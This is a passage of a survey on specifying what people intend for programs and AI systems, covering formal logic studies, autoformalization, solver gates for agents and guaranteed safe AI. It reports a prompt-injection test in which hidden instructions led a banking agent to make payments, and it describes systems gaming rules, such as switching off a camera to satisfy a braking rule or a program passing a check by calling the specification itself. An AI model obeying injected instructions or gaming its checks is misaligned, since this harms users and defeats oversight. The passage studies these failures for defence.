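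| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47 | 28 | 47 |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out G, the operator for "always". Without it, the nursery rule is b → ¬n, which applies only to the first moment and lets the robot enter the nursery a minute later while the baby is asleep. When people read formulas, many forgot that "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually. Eighteen of the 2021 students' wrong answers were reasonable, because they fitted a reading of the English that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is off now.

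*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) set a harder task using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed. Its 62 participants saw formulas that restricted a team's movements in a game of capture the flag. For each formula, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. On average, they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50 percent.

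Participants leaned towards approving formulas. When a formula allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reader who checks a specification this way could miss that it is too loose. Replacing the symbols with English words didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants liked that format best. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

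Part of the difficulty was working out the consequences of the formula, which a model checker could have done if someone had also written "the team wins" as a formula. A user checking a specification against their own intent usually has no formula for that intent, so they have to imagine the unwanted behaviours themselves.

### Showing instead of writing

People may find it easier to show what they want. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) describes an experiment in which 35 people looked at eight pictures of coloured objects packed in a box. The layouts all followed the same 12 rules, which the participants weren't told. The participants packed eight boxes in the same way, described the patterns in English, and then wrote them in a simple formal language they had just learned. An algorithm also inferred rules from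 each person's boxes. It kept a rule if all eight boxes satisfied it and random placement had less than a 5 percent chance of producing that result.

The table shows the percentage of people whose boxes, English or formulas included each rule.

| Rules | Inferred from boxes | Written in English | Written in logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 94 | 80–86 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 83 | 20 |
| 7 to 9 | 88–91 | 63 | 6–9 |
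| 10 to 12 | 74–88 | 3 | 0–3 |

A computer then packed one box using the inferred rules and another using the rules each person had written in logic. Participants generally agreed that the first box matched their own patterns and disagreed that the second did.

The comparison puts logic at a disadvantage because the participants were beginners. It also doesn't show whether people intended all the inferred rules. Only one person in 35 stated each of the last three rules in English, yet most people's boxes followed them. People may follow rules they don't think to mention, or these rules may be side effects of others. The algorithm can rule out chance, but it can't distinguish a purpose from a habit. If a parent shows the robot the way to the kitchen ten times and always keeps to the left of the hall, the robot can't determine from this whether the parent cares about staying on the left.

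### Asking about the right cases

Users can also judge examples that a computer chooses. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, chooses examples on which possible programs disagree. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It gives each test the score

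(size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group),

where one group of programs passes the test and the other fails. A test that splits six programs three against three scores 1, and a test they all pass scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test first and says whether it is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

In Lahiri's example, a user requests the elements two lists share and is asked whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should produce 2, 2. A user who says no wants each shared element only once. But the method depends on the candidate programs. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, they will all give the same output for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, and TiCoder will have no basis for asking whether the user wants 1, 3, 4 instead.

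Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each programmer had to find the correct program, if there was one, among up to five suggestions. They succeeded 40 percent of the time without TiCoder. When they first judged two proposed tests, they succeeded 84 percent of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

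One task shows why supplying outputs was harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. After a single mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

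The conditions were favourable. The tasks came from a public set of programming problems, so participants checked programs against a clear intent that someone else had stated. The researchers also chose tests that would each catch one or two of the five programs.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a similar method to find temporal formulas. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two, computes a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. For example, to decide between G(b → ¬n) and ¬n U ¬b, it could ask a parent about a day when the baby wakes and falls asleep again, and the robot then enters the nursery. The parent can answer without seeing either formula.

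The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared its best guess with every rival. It started with ten examples and then needed an average of 6.2 questions when a run could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 when every run had to be possible in a given environment. There were sometimes millions of candidates. However, the "user" was a program that never made mistakes. A parent's wrong answer could eliminate the right formula, as in TiCoder. The questions also can't cover anything that has no atom, so without one for "there is a fire", none of them will mention fires.

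### Altering the answers

A few correct examples can also reveal that a specification is too loose, before anyone writes a program. Lahiri's method first checks that the specification accepts each correct output. It then changes the outputs, for instance by dropping or adding a number, and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects.

He applied it to the "common elements" specification that experts had labelled "strong" although an empty list satisfies it. For the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct output is [4, 5]. The specification rejects the altered output [6], because 6 isn't in both lists, but it accepts [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6, where 1 would mean it rejected every altered output.

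Lahiri tried the method on 64 Dafny specifications. The scores mostly agreed with people's labels, but at least two more "strong" specifications turned out to be too loose. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a million would pass for most lists. The method also exposed errors in the examples, such as one that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

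The score's reliability depends on the alterations, which Lahiri notes should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make. An alteration can also produce another correct answer. If the user doesn't care about order, the output 5, 4 is as good as 4, 5, and a specification that rejects it is too strict.

### Agreement without the user

Checks like these take up the user's time. An alternative is to have models formalise the same request more than once and compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this with the rules for who may join a clinical trial. One model wrote a Dafny specification from the text, another wrote a program from it, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the specification.

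With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two versions matched for 59.3 percent of the documents. For another 26.4 percent, they set incompatible limits for the same quantity. Some of the disagreement may be due to the prompts, since one called for a literal reading and the other for limits that the text only implied. The versions from a newer pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, matched only 34.4 percent of the time.

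Agreement is evidence only if the two versions are independent. In a preliminary test, Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt. Because the models shared that list, the test could not reveal differences in how they interpreted the text. In the main experiment, one program passed because it just called the specification it was supposed to match.

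Voting, which picks the most common formalisation, can fail because separate attempts can share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct, but eight others accepted −1 as the answer for every list, so the faulty version won the vote.

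Dai and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" in the opposite sense to Lahiri. They call a specification "unsound" when it is too loose and "incomplete" when it is too strict.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model work in two artificial languages:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and builds two small languages from the pieces. Each language can express all the original specifications, but the same specification has a different structure in each.
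3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions, looks for equivalent specifications in the two languages. The method accepts only these.

The idea is that a model can't repeat a mistake by reusing the same pattern of symbols. The table gives percentages for two sets of programming problems. The first two rows are averages over three model settings, with the best alternative method in each setting.

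| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that were correct, best alternative | 55 | 43 |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, two languages | 60 | 57 |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, voting | 73 | 49 |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, two languages | 30 | 9 |

Dai and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.0 and 42.9 percent in the share of accepted specifications that were correct. About four in ten accepted specifications still failed a test or couldn't be confirmed, and the method accepted no specification for most tasks. Accepting so few was partly justified, because the models' initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39 percent of HumanEval+ tasks and 13 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks.

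Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but did not eliminate them. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22 percent of the time on HumanEval+, compared with 25 percent for pairs in ordinary logic. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 6 percent, compared with 10 percent.

Disagreement between the languages can be more useful than agreement. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but its description doesn't cover empty words. In ordinary logic, most specifications gave "true" for an empty word, so a majority vote would have hidden the question. In one artificial language, all ten specifications gave "true", while in the other, eight of ten gave "false". This disagreement exposes the question, which a user could quickly settle if asked.

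These methods all compare translations of the same text, so they can't find a condition that the text leaves out. If every translation of "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, the translations will agree however many languages are used, but a person who wanted every repeated number removed entirely, leaving 1, 3, 4, will still get the wrong specification.

### Putting the formula back into English

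Back-translation turns a formula into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with what they meant. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses this for signal temporal logic. A model translates the request into a formula, which another step restates in English. If the user rejects the restatement, they explain what is wrong and the model tries again until they accept it.

For example, a user says that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"), so the restatement reads that the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replies that it must stay closed throughout, and the model corrects the operator.

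On 500 requirements, with a language model playing the user, the loop raised the accuracy of the strongest models from about 89 to 99 percent. Accuracy was 10 to 27 percentage points lower when the simulated user said only that the formula was wrong, with no explanation. The weakest model barely improved, from 6.8 to 7.8 percent, because it couldn't use the corrections.

Real users tried the loop in 280 sessions and accepted a formula in 72 percent of them. With each of the four strongest models, the rate was at least 92 percent. These rates measure how often the restatement looked right to users, not how often the formula was right. In a separate audit, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas, but those had been accepted automatically. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study approved too many formulas even when they read them in English, though they had to think through every possible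 plan. Answering "Is this what you meant?" is easier, but a user who tends to say yes could still miss a fault.

The restatement can also fail to reveal a mistake. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare restatements with the original instructions and score how suspicious each translation looked. The probability that a wrong translation would get a higher score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 for a logic of spatial relations but only 0.63 for signal temporal logic. Different models produced the translations for the two logics, so the logic may not explain the whole difference.

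Wang and colleagues combine this score with a measure of how much repeated translations disagree, and use the result to decide when to withhold a formula. They set the cut-off using n examples with known correct formulas. If k wrong translations would get through at a given cut-off, it is allowed only when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable risk. With 99 examples and a risk of 5 percent, at most four wrong translations may get through. The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 5 percent of all requests lead to an accepted but wrong formula. If the system accepts only half of the requests, up to 10 percent of the formulas it accepts could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the examples, and "wrong" means different from a reference formula, which may itself miss what the user wanted.

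### Formal languages for ordinary readers

Another approach is to design a formal language that users can read directly. Councilman and colleagues did this for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. Their system, Astrogator, expresses the user's request as a formal query that looks much like English. Once the user confirms the query, a verifier checks AI-written code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier approved 83 percent of correct programs and caught 92 percent of incorrect ones.

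These figures measure the verifier's performance, not whether users notice that a query is wrong. The query also lacks any details that the user left out. For example, the query for "create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify who should own the file or be able to read it, so Councilman and colleagues expect such specifications to be looser than the user's intent.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) makes specifications easier to follow by building them from small named parts. In one puzzle, a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column of a grid, and the program must decide whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to place it. The top level of the specification requires a "yes" answer to come with a valid position where a bomb would destroy every wall, and allows a "no" answer only if no such position exists. A reader can check this much before looking at how "valid" is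 defined. If the user gives an example that numbers the rows from 1 and the definition of "valid" numbers them from 0, the system can detect the conflict while other parts are still unwritten.

Both designs are plausible, but readability needs testing with readers. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

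### Checking a learned interpretation

When a language model acts on a request directly, the user has no formula to read or restate. The user can still try cases, as with TiCoder, but the results are less reliable. A program that passes a test will normally pass it again, but the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment often failed at an underspecified task that they had completed on another attempt.

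Revealing cases are also harder to find for a network. Roy and Huang's program can compute a run that separates two formulas, but a network has no list of rival interpretations to compare. Researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's tendency to go to the right-hand end of the level only when they thought of moving the coin.

Formal queries can help people explore such behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets people with no training in logic ask about a trained agent by building a temporal logic query from drop-down menus. The menus are based on questions that people asked in their own words during pilot studies. A parent could use a similar tool to look for times when the robot entered the nursery during a nap, but would first have to suspect that it might.

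A user can also ask the model to restate the task before it starts. This may expose a misunderstanding, such as a plan to keep one copy of each number. It is a weaker check than restating a formula, because the verifier will enforce the formula, but nothing makes the model follow its own restatement. The restatement may also fail to mention an important gap in the request. Wen and colleagues' research agents usually gave no sign of noticing that a question lacked information.

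Looking inside the network could remove the need to rely on the model's own account. Gressel and colleagues' interpreter recovered most instructions from a model's internal states, but did less well with heavily constrained prompts. It also found many harmful instructions that the model had not carried out. A parent could use such a tool to learn that a robot's network represents "stay out of the nursery", but not whether the robot will obey when the baby starts to cry.

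## Can logic and learned meaning be combined?

A family that can't tell whether their robot's network will obey "stay out of the nursery" could put a small program between the network and the wheels. The network would still interpret requests, but the program would store the nursery rule as a formula and block any movement that broke it.

Researchers combine logic and learned meaning in several ways. Some use a language model to translate a policy into logic and a solver to enforce it. Others put learned parts inside the formulas, such as a camera system that decides whether a baby is asleep. Still others use probability to infer what a person meant from what they said and did. Each design still requires people to trust something unproven.

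### Checking an answer against a policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it using an invented policy for a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off, but any discount adds a $10 fee.
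- Credits can pay for up to half of the admission price. Each is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and they come in blocks of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25 percent.
- A 10 percent tax applies to the "final expense".

A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. The service checks this in four steps:

1. A language model has already translated the policy into variables and rules. One rule is isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee.
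2. Three language models separately translate the conversation. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that the budget is $35.40. The conclusion is ¬isEntryAllowed.
3. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false. It finds one, so the service doesn't approve the answer.

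Without credits, the senior pays $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax. Using 15 credits shrinks the discount and raises the price to $38.13 before tax. But the credits take $15 off that price and cost only $9, so the senior spends $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it, six cents less than the senior has. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

The solver's arithmetic is reliable, but the result also depends on how the language model translated the policy. If the park charges tax on the full $38.13 instead of on the money the visitor spends, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver will apply whichever reading of "final expense" is in the rules, so someone who knows the park's practice has to check the rules.

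An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents. The table compares its results with those of language models that judged the answers directly.

| Checker | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Other answers approved, of 558 | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
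| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The researchers emphasise that only 10 of 1,689 decisions, or 0.6 percent, were wrong approvals, but a checker that approved nothing would make none. The service's approvals were only slightly more reliable than Sonnet 4.5's, and it approved far fewer correct answers. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for regulated businesses, which can send unapproved answers back to the chatbot or to a person.

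Nobody had corrected the formal policies in that test. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The service then approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 other answers, down from 2. About two-thirds of the test cases were available during the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. The work also showed that the policy, which offers a refund after a five-hour delay, is unclear about whether passengers who still took the flight can get one.

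### Stopping an agent's actions

Solvers can also check what an agent is about to do. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, put a solver between an airline's customer-service agent and its tools. The share of the agent's booking changes that were invalid fell from about half to 29 percent, although the agent also made slightly fewer correct changes.

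The researchers first had a language model write the airline's policy as rules, but the results contained syntax errors or left out essential conditions. They then tried Amazon's tool, which produced a more complete translation. This translation was still too loose, because it allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking without forbidding it later. People who read "you may cancel within 24 hours" usually infer that they can't cancel after that. The translation left out this implication, and the researchers had to repair such rules by hand.

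Their solver also treats missing information differently from Amazon's service. It allows an action if some way of filling in the unknown facts would satisfy the rules, while Amazon's service approves a conclusion only if it is true in every case. The chatbot's answer about the park would pass under the solver's standard, since there is a case in which the senior can't get in. A designer has to choose between these standards, and Amazon's stricter one is safer for an irreversible action.

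Another weakness is that a language model supplies the solver with facts from the conversation. If the model misreads the booking date, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong date. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids this by using a language model only to draft the rules in advance. Its gate, the program that allows or blocks each action, takes facts from tool results and the user's messages and ignores the agent's own claims.

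The share of data-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on an airline benchmark and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on a retail benchmark. Yu and colleagues counted violations against their own encoding of the policy, so the figures measure agreement with that encoding.

Many drafted rules were unusable. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up users to authenticate them, so no conversation could have proceeded. A program that compares rules with the list of available tools repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts for faults of this kind. This check requires no information about what the airline wants, because a rule that prevents its own condition from ever being met is wrong under any interpretation of the instruction.

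Other faults are harder to detect. In a banking test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read. One of the gate's rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. The attackers succeeded in 46.5 percent of runs without the gate and in none with it. But the rule was too loose in 8 of 288 runs, in which the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the history. It was also too strict, because the gate refused to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

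With these gates, people no longer have to trust the agent to remember and obey the policy, but they still have to trust the rules and the records that supply the facts. Automatic translation can at least make the rules more complete. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that its translations covered substantially more of a written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did.

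Some policies contain words that are hard to translate into logic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example "do not share sensitive data", because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. A formula can contain an atom for "sensitive", but something else has to decide when the atom is true.

### Learned detectors inside exact rules

A neural network can make that decision. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe specifications written in logic whose atoms get their meaning from learned components. For a self-driving car, let p be "a pedestrian is in the car's path" and s "the car is braking". People want

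G(p → s).

The car's software has no direct access to p. It has a detector, whose output d is true when the network classifies something in the camera image as a pedestrian. The software's designers can therefore prove only

G(d → s).

The proof supports the rule people want to the extent that d is true whenever p is. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the misses are independent. The probability that it detects all of the next 1,000 pedestrians is

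(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance of at least one miss is 63 percent, even with a flawless proof. For a 99 percent chance of no misses, the detector could miss only about one pedestrian in 100,000.

A second detector helps if it fails independently. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same one only once in a million, and the chance of detecting all of 1,000 pedestrians rises to 99.9 percent. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in fog that blinds both detectors, the chance of missing at least one pedestrian in 1,000 is about 10 percent. More testing on clear days wouldn't reveal this shared failure.

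The designers could make the detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer people, but the car would then brake for more letter boxes. In logical terms, this makes the rule stricter. A formula cannot determine the right balance, which depends on how much people mind unnecessary braking.

Optimisation adds another difficulty, because a system can satisfy G(d → s) by switching off the camera so that d is never true. A planner searching for the fastest route the rule permits might also favour dark streets, where the detector works badly. The detector's error rate from ordinary driving would then no longer apply, because the planner would have changed the driving conditions.

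The same problem arises with the results of a robot's own actions. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) trains robot skills to generate movements and predict what those movements will make true, such as that the robot is holding a book. A planner can use these predictions to combine skills, check progress and plan again after a failure. A proof about the plan depends on the answers to three questions that Quartey separates: whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal map still matches the world.

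### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use learned and logical parts in a much broader proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

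The verifier needs a world model because people care about outcomes. Without one, it could show that the household robot never plays music above a certain volume. To show that the robot is unlikely to wake the baby, the verifier also needs a model of how sound travels through the house and how babies sleep.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The model checker for the nursery rule used this approach when it allowed for the baby falling asleep at any moment.

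*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Natural-language rules interpreted by an opaque AI system are at level 2, logic with learned atoms is at level 4, and a complete encoding of everything people want is at level 7. The ranking doesn't measure how feasible the approaches are, and nobody has come close to level 7.

The most direct objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, whatever happened before, then a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for the pedestrian detector, so the guarantee weakens just as quickly as n grows. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on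 assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general human-level abilities). They want proofs to cover the hardware too, so that sensors and chips provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering. They would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that people can verify. This would remove some learned atoms, provided that someone could write or extract a program that recognises, for example, pedestrians.

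### What can a proof guarantee about the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its onboard software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

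Dickson also thinks the most serious dangers are too complex to model. Predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed data about a particular body, but a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

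Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson doesn't object to rough estimates of failure rates, but doubts they would be good enough. Knowing that a DNA-making machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time is much less useful than knowing it never will.

A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a narrower goal of building machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This doesn't require simulating the body, because a program can check each order against a list, and a proof can cover every possible order. The specification is too loose, since it allows dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, but it may still prevent a great deal of harm.

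A harder problem arises for models meant to include everything that might happen. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both correct and useful. The designer of the nursery rule faced the same difficulty, and had to either keep the robot out altogether or assume, unrealistically, that the baby would never doze off while the robot was in the room.

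Using a learned world model doesn't avoid this. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a survey that accurate predictions alone can't establish safety, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or evaluates can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that a verifier can analyse, with a measurable gap between the simplified model and the environment. Researchers could then estimate ε, at least in conditions like those they had measured.

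Dickson is right that no proof covers the physical world without assumptions, but proofs can still be useful. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. The proofs closed off a route that attackers would otherwise have used, though they didn't guarantee a safe flight.

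### A change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed until Ammann took over. It initially aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 the agency stopped choosing teams to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and verification. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become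 less likely.

The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. This focus is closer to what Dickson thinks formal verification can do, although the programme gives different reasons for the change. The programme's longer-term candidates still include physical systems such as medical devices and energy networks.

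Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme is therefore research on ways to help people write and inspect both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Inferring what a speaker meant

A gate enforces a rule without considering why someone wrote it. Another way to combine logic and learning starts from an exact literal meaning and uses probability to infer the speaker's intention. The best-known method is the rational speech acts model, which goes back to work by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012. It turns Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker into three formulas. Let m be a possible meaning and u an utterance:

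- The literal listener believes m with probability L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m).
- The speaker chooses u with probability S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m | u) − C(u)]).
- The pragmatic listener believes m with probability L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m).

Here ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the words literally fit the meaning and 0 if they don't, and P(m) is the probability of the meaning before anyone speaks. C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α measures how carefully the speaker chooses words. The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

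In the "remove duplicates" example, suppose again that nine people in ten want to keep one copy of each number. The speaker can say "remove duplicates", which fits both readings, or "drop every number that occurs more than once", which fits only the drop-all reading. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1 and ignore effort.

1. A literal listener who hears "remove duplicates" gives the keep-one reading a probability of 0.9 and the drop-all reading 0.1. The longer phrase would make the drop-all reading certain.
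2. In this example, a speaker who wants keep-one can only say "remove duplicates". A speaker who wants drop-all chooses between the phrases with weights of 0.1 and 1, so says "remove duplicates" with probability 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.
3. The pragmatic listener compares 0.9 × 1 with 0.1 × 1/11. The keep-one reading now has a probability of 0.99.

The listener has reasoned that someone who wanted the unusual result would probably have said so. People reason like this. In Frank and Goodman's experiments, participants bet on which object a speaker meant by a single word, and the model's predictions matched their bets closely.

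But the calculation assumes that speakers know both readings and choose their words to distinguish them. Many programmers who type "remove duplicates" have never noticed the ambiguity. If everyone who wants the drop-all reading uses the short phrase, the right probability for the other reading is still 0.9. The pragmatic listener has then become more confident without good reason, which leaves the one person in ten who wants drop-all worse off than with a literal listener.

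### Working towards a goal the machine doesn't know

That extra confidence matters when a machine has to decide whether to ask. Suppose that a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and a wrong guess causes 20. If the machine's guess has a 0.9 probability of being right, the expected annoyance from guessing is 2, so it should ask. If the probability is 0.99, the expected annoyance is 0.2, so it should go ahead.

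Assistance games generalise this kind of decision. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. They both do best when the machine learns from the person's words, actions and corrections, and the person makes their wishes easy to learn.

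If a cleaning robot's reward is fixed as the amount of dust it collects, the robot has no reason to respond when someone in the family objects to it emptying its bag on the floor. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain about the goal, so the objection is evidence that collecting dust isn't quite what the family wants, and the robot has a reason to stop and check.

The machine still needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the usual problems of learning rewards apply. Most kinds of data are consistent with several reward functions, no matter how much data there is.

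Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a working assistant on similar principles in 2024, called CLIPS, for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for both of them and mentions part of it. For each possible goal g, the person's actions a and words u, it estimates

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a, u | g).

A planner with an explicit model of the environment works out what someone with each goal would do. A language model estimates how likely that person would be to use those words as part of each plan. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its probability.

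One test used a grid where coloured keys open doors of the same colour and the person wants one of several gems. Suppose the person asks, "Can you get me that key?" while walking towards the blue door. There is a red key and a blue key, and the request fits both equally well. If someone who wanted the gem behind the blue door would take those steps with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted the gem behind the red door would take them with probability 0.2, the assistant should be 80 percent confident that the person needs the blue key.

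Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested CLIPS on simulated household tasks. In both settings it was significantly more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can interpret images. It also beat a system that used a language model to follow instructions literally, and versions of itself that used only words or only actions as evidence. Its conclusions were close to those of human raters. Current models might do much better than GPT-4V. The advantage over the versions with one kind of evidence is more informative, because it shows that words and actions each contributed something.

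CLIPS chooses from a list of goals that its designers supply. If a person wants something that isn't on the list, that goal has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

### Which problems disappear and which move?

The table compares the designs by how well they match intent in foreseen cases, what they do in unforeseen ones, and what people have to check.

| Design | Foreseen cases | Unforeseen cases | What people have to check |
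|---|---|---|---|
| Policy translated into logic | Applies the rule every time | Follows the formula even if the result is absurd | The rules and the source of the facts |
| Learned atoms in formulas | Applies the rule when the detector is right | May recognise unfamiliar examples, with an unknown error rate | The formula, and the detector in the conditions where it will work |
| Goal inference | Uses words and actions to choose between goals | Can ask or hedge between listed goals, but can't infer a new one | The list of goals and the model of how people speak and act |

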